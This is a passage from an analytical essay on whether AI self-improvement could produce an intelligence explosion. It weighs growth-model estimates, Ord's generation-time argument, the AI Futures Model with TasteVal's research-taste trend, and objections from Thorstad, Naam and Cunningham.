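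Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress. Like r, each return has to be above 1 for an explosion. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both were above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli says the data are too noisy to treat this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a firmer result. On these figures, the cost of running AI researchers is a more likely obstacle than the tasks they can't do.

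But the capability figure depends on treating long tasks as hard and short ones as easy. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task below some length and none above it, and calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.

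This is a poor way to measure judgement. An experienced researcher may need only a minute to see that an approach has failed, so under the model's assumptions AI could have made that decision years ago. Yet agents in the shadow evaluations kept working on failed approaches for days. If short decisions like this are among the last tasks that AI learns to do well, capability may be a tighter limit than Tadepalli's estimate suggests. Anthropic has better data. It has divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far it has automated each one, but Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings because the company has published only totals.

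### How long each round takes

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. But a laboratory has to build an improved system before it can use it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed for one round of improvement the "generation time" and shows that it determines which kinds of explosion are possible.

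In the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion, a mathematical singularity, capability would reach infinity by a definite date. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

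If each round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a finite number of rounds can fit into four years. Ord proves that in this case capability can't become infinite by any date, no matter how much each round adds. He thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting the software around itself, take only seconds, but they cover a small part of what makes AI better and would probably soon stop producing gains. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more.

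Few people working on this expect infinite capability, so the result matters mostly for the shape of an explosion. Ord thinks growth might speed up as AI shortens each round, settle at a very fast but constant rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and level off when AI reaches some other limit.

The constant rate could still be alarming. Suppose each round doubles a system's capability on some scale. The first round takes six months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. After two years, the system's capability would have doubled 16 times, an increase of about 65,000-fold. If every round took six months, it would have doubled only four times, a 16-fold increase.

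Judgement affects the generation time because some decisions take a long time to prove right or wrong. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of training data will slow the early stages of an explosion but won't stop it from accelerating. Each new kind of AI system starts without its own stock of data, so the shortage makes every step harder by roughly the same amount, and each step can still be shorter than the last.

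If a shortage of judgement lengthens every step by the same proportion, each step can still take half as long as the one before. For example, steps of 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months if each took 50 per cent longer. If each step instead requires an extra six-month wait to find out whether a research direction was right, those steps take 18, 12 and 9 months, and no step can take less than six. Learning judgement from slow projects looks more like a fixed wait, unless small experiments can predict their results.

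Ord also warns that an explosion in one measure may not improve other abilities. Even unlimited effective compute might not help much in areas where a program can't reliably rate the results, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can. A system could then become extraordinarily efficient at those tasks while its judgement in open-ended work stopped improving.

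### What TasteVal does to a forecast

The AI Futures Model includes judgement as a separate variable, called research taste. Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the model in December 2025. In this model, what happens after AI fully automates coding depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves as AI gets more capable. If taste improves fast enough, the model produces a "taste-only singularity", in which AI's contribution to research keeps doubling in less and less time because of better taste alone.

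Before TasteVal, forecasters had to guess how fast taste was improving. Kokotajlo's figures from August 2026 implied that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of general ability. Since the release of GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier on TasteVal has doubled every 4.6 points. Jaffe and Sherburn used this faster rate in 10,000 simulations, with the following effect.

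| | Kokotajlo's figures | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points for taste to double | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 (mid-2030) | 2028.9 (late 2028) |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that a trend that has lasted less than a year will continue, and that taste improves as fast in a leading laboratory as it does on tasks that use one chip and have quick, reliable scores. It also assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to solve, are improving just as quickly.

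The trend is also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the doubling of taste is 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure of about 8. Before GPT-5.2, taste doubled every 15.7 points. The final scores on TasteVal don't show the recent acceleration, so a forecast that used them might move much less. However, the AI Futures Model treats taste as a way to save compute, and the compute multiplier measures that more directly than the final scores do.

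In the simulations, the arrival date of superintelligence depends heavily on how fast judgement improves. Increasing that rate by less than a factor of two brings the median date forward by about a year and a half. By the same reasoning, evidence that models are slow to learn how to choose problems should push the estimated date back.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are implausible because good ideas get harder to find, any slow part of the process can become a bottleneck, and physical limits will eventually stop growth. For instance, the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips rose about 18-fold between the early 1970s and the 2010s.

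The growth models use β to account for ideas getting harder to find. It is harder to tell whether AI labour can grow fast enough to overcome that difficulty. Chipmakers had to hire and train their additional researchers, but a fully automated laboratory could add AI researchers by making its software more efficient. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates suggest that this would be enough. Thorstad can fairly reply that two of their three intervals include values below 1, and that such an extraordinary claim needs stronger evidence. Chan and Ord accept that physical limits will eventually stop an explosion, so the disagreement here is about how much progress could happen before then.

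Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. An undated post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses chess to make the same argument. If designing machines has similar diminishing returns, self-improvement might speed up progress only slightly. For example, if a system improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its own intelligence, its growth would be barely faster than linear. The post concludes that this possibility casts doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

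Ord explains that chess is weaker evidence than it looks because Elo, the standard rating system, is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the roughly linear rise in chess programs' Elo ratings is exponential growth in their odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so linear progress in Elo isn't necessarily slow. For self-improvement, how much each gain helps with the next round of research matters more, and chess ratings can't measure that.

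### Naam's estimate of the loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but he argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that progress shows no sign of running away. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

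METR's assessment of Anthropic, published a month later, found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. This counts against the claim that nothing is accelerating. It doesn't refute Naam's main argument, because a laboratory can speed up by adding staff and chips while the self-improvement loop is still too weak to continue without them.

Another estimate puts the shortfall much lower. As Jaffe and Sherburn summarise it, *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, finds that the loop can sustain itself if each extra ECI point raises effective research effort by at least about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current figure at about 9 per cent, so the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. They may not measure the loop's strength as Naam does, but the gap between the two estimates shows how much the size of the shortfall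 depends on the choice of model.

Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for later work. When Jaffe and Sherburn added TasteVal's trend, the loop could sustain itself across most of the plausible range if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money went to human researchers, the loop could sustain itself only under the more favourable half of the assumptions. If experiments also took more than about 30 per cent of the budget, it couldn't sustain itself.

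How soon laboratories could stop paying for human judgement depends partly on how much of AI research can be scored reliably. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, largely because he thinks much of it can. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) gives the examples of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He argues that improvements in learning methods are so general that they show up on many measures. The transformer, for example, was first shown to work well in translation.

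One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replies that most of the work of building general AI is defining measures that a system can't exploit. Patel's examples show that useful measures exist, but researchers had to think of them and decide they were worth improving. If AI systems exhaust each measure faster than people can devise a better one, people will spend a growing share of their research time devising measures.
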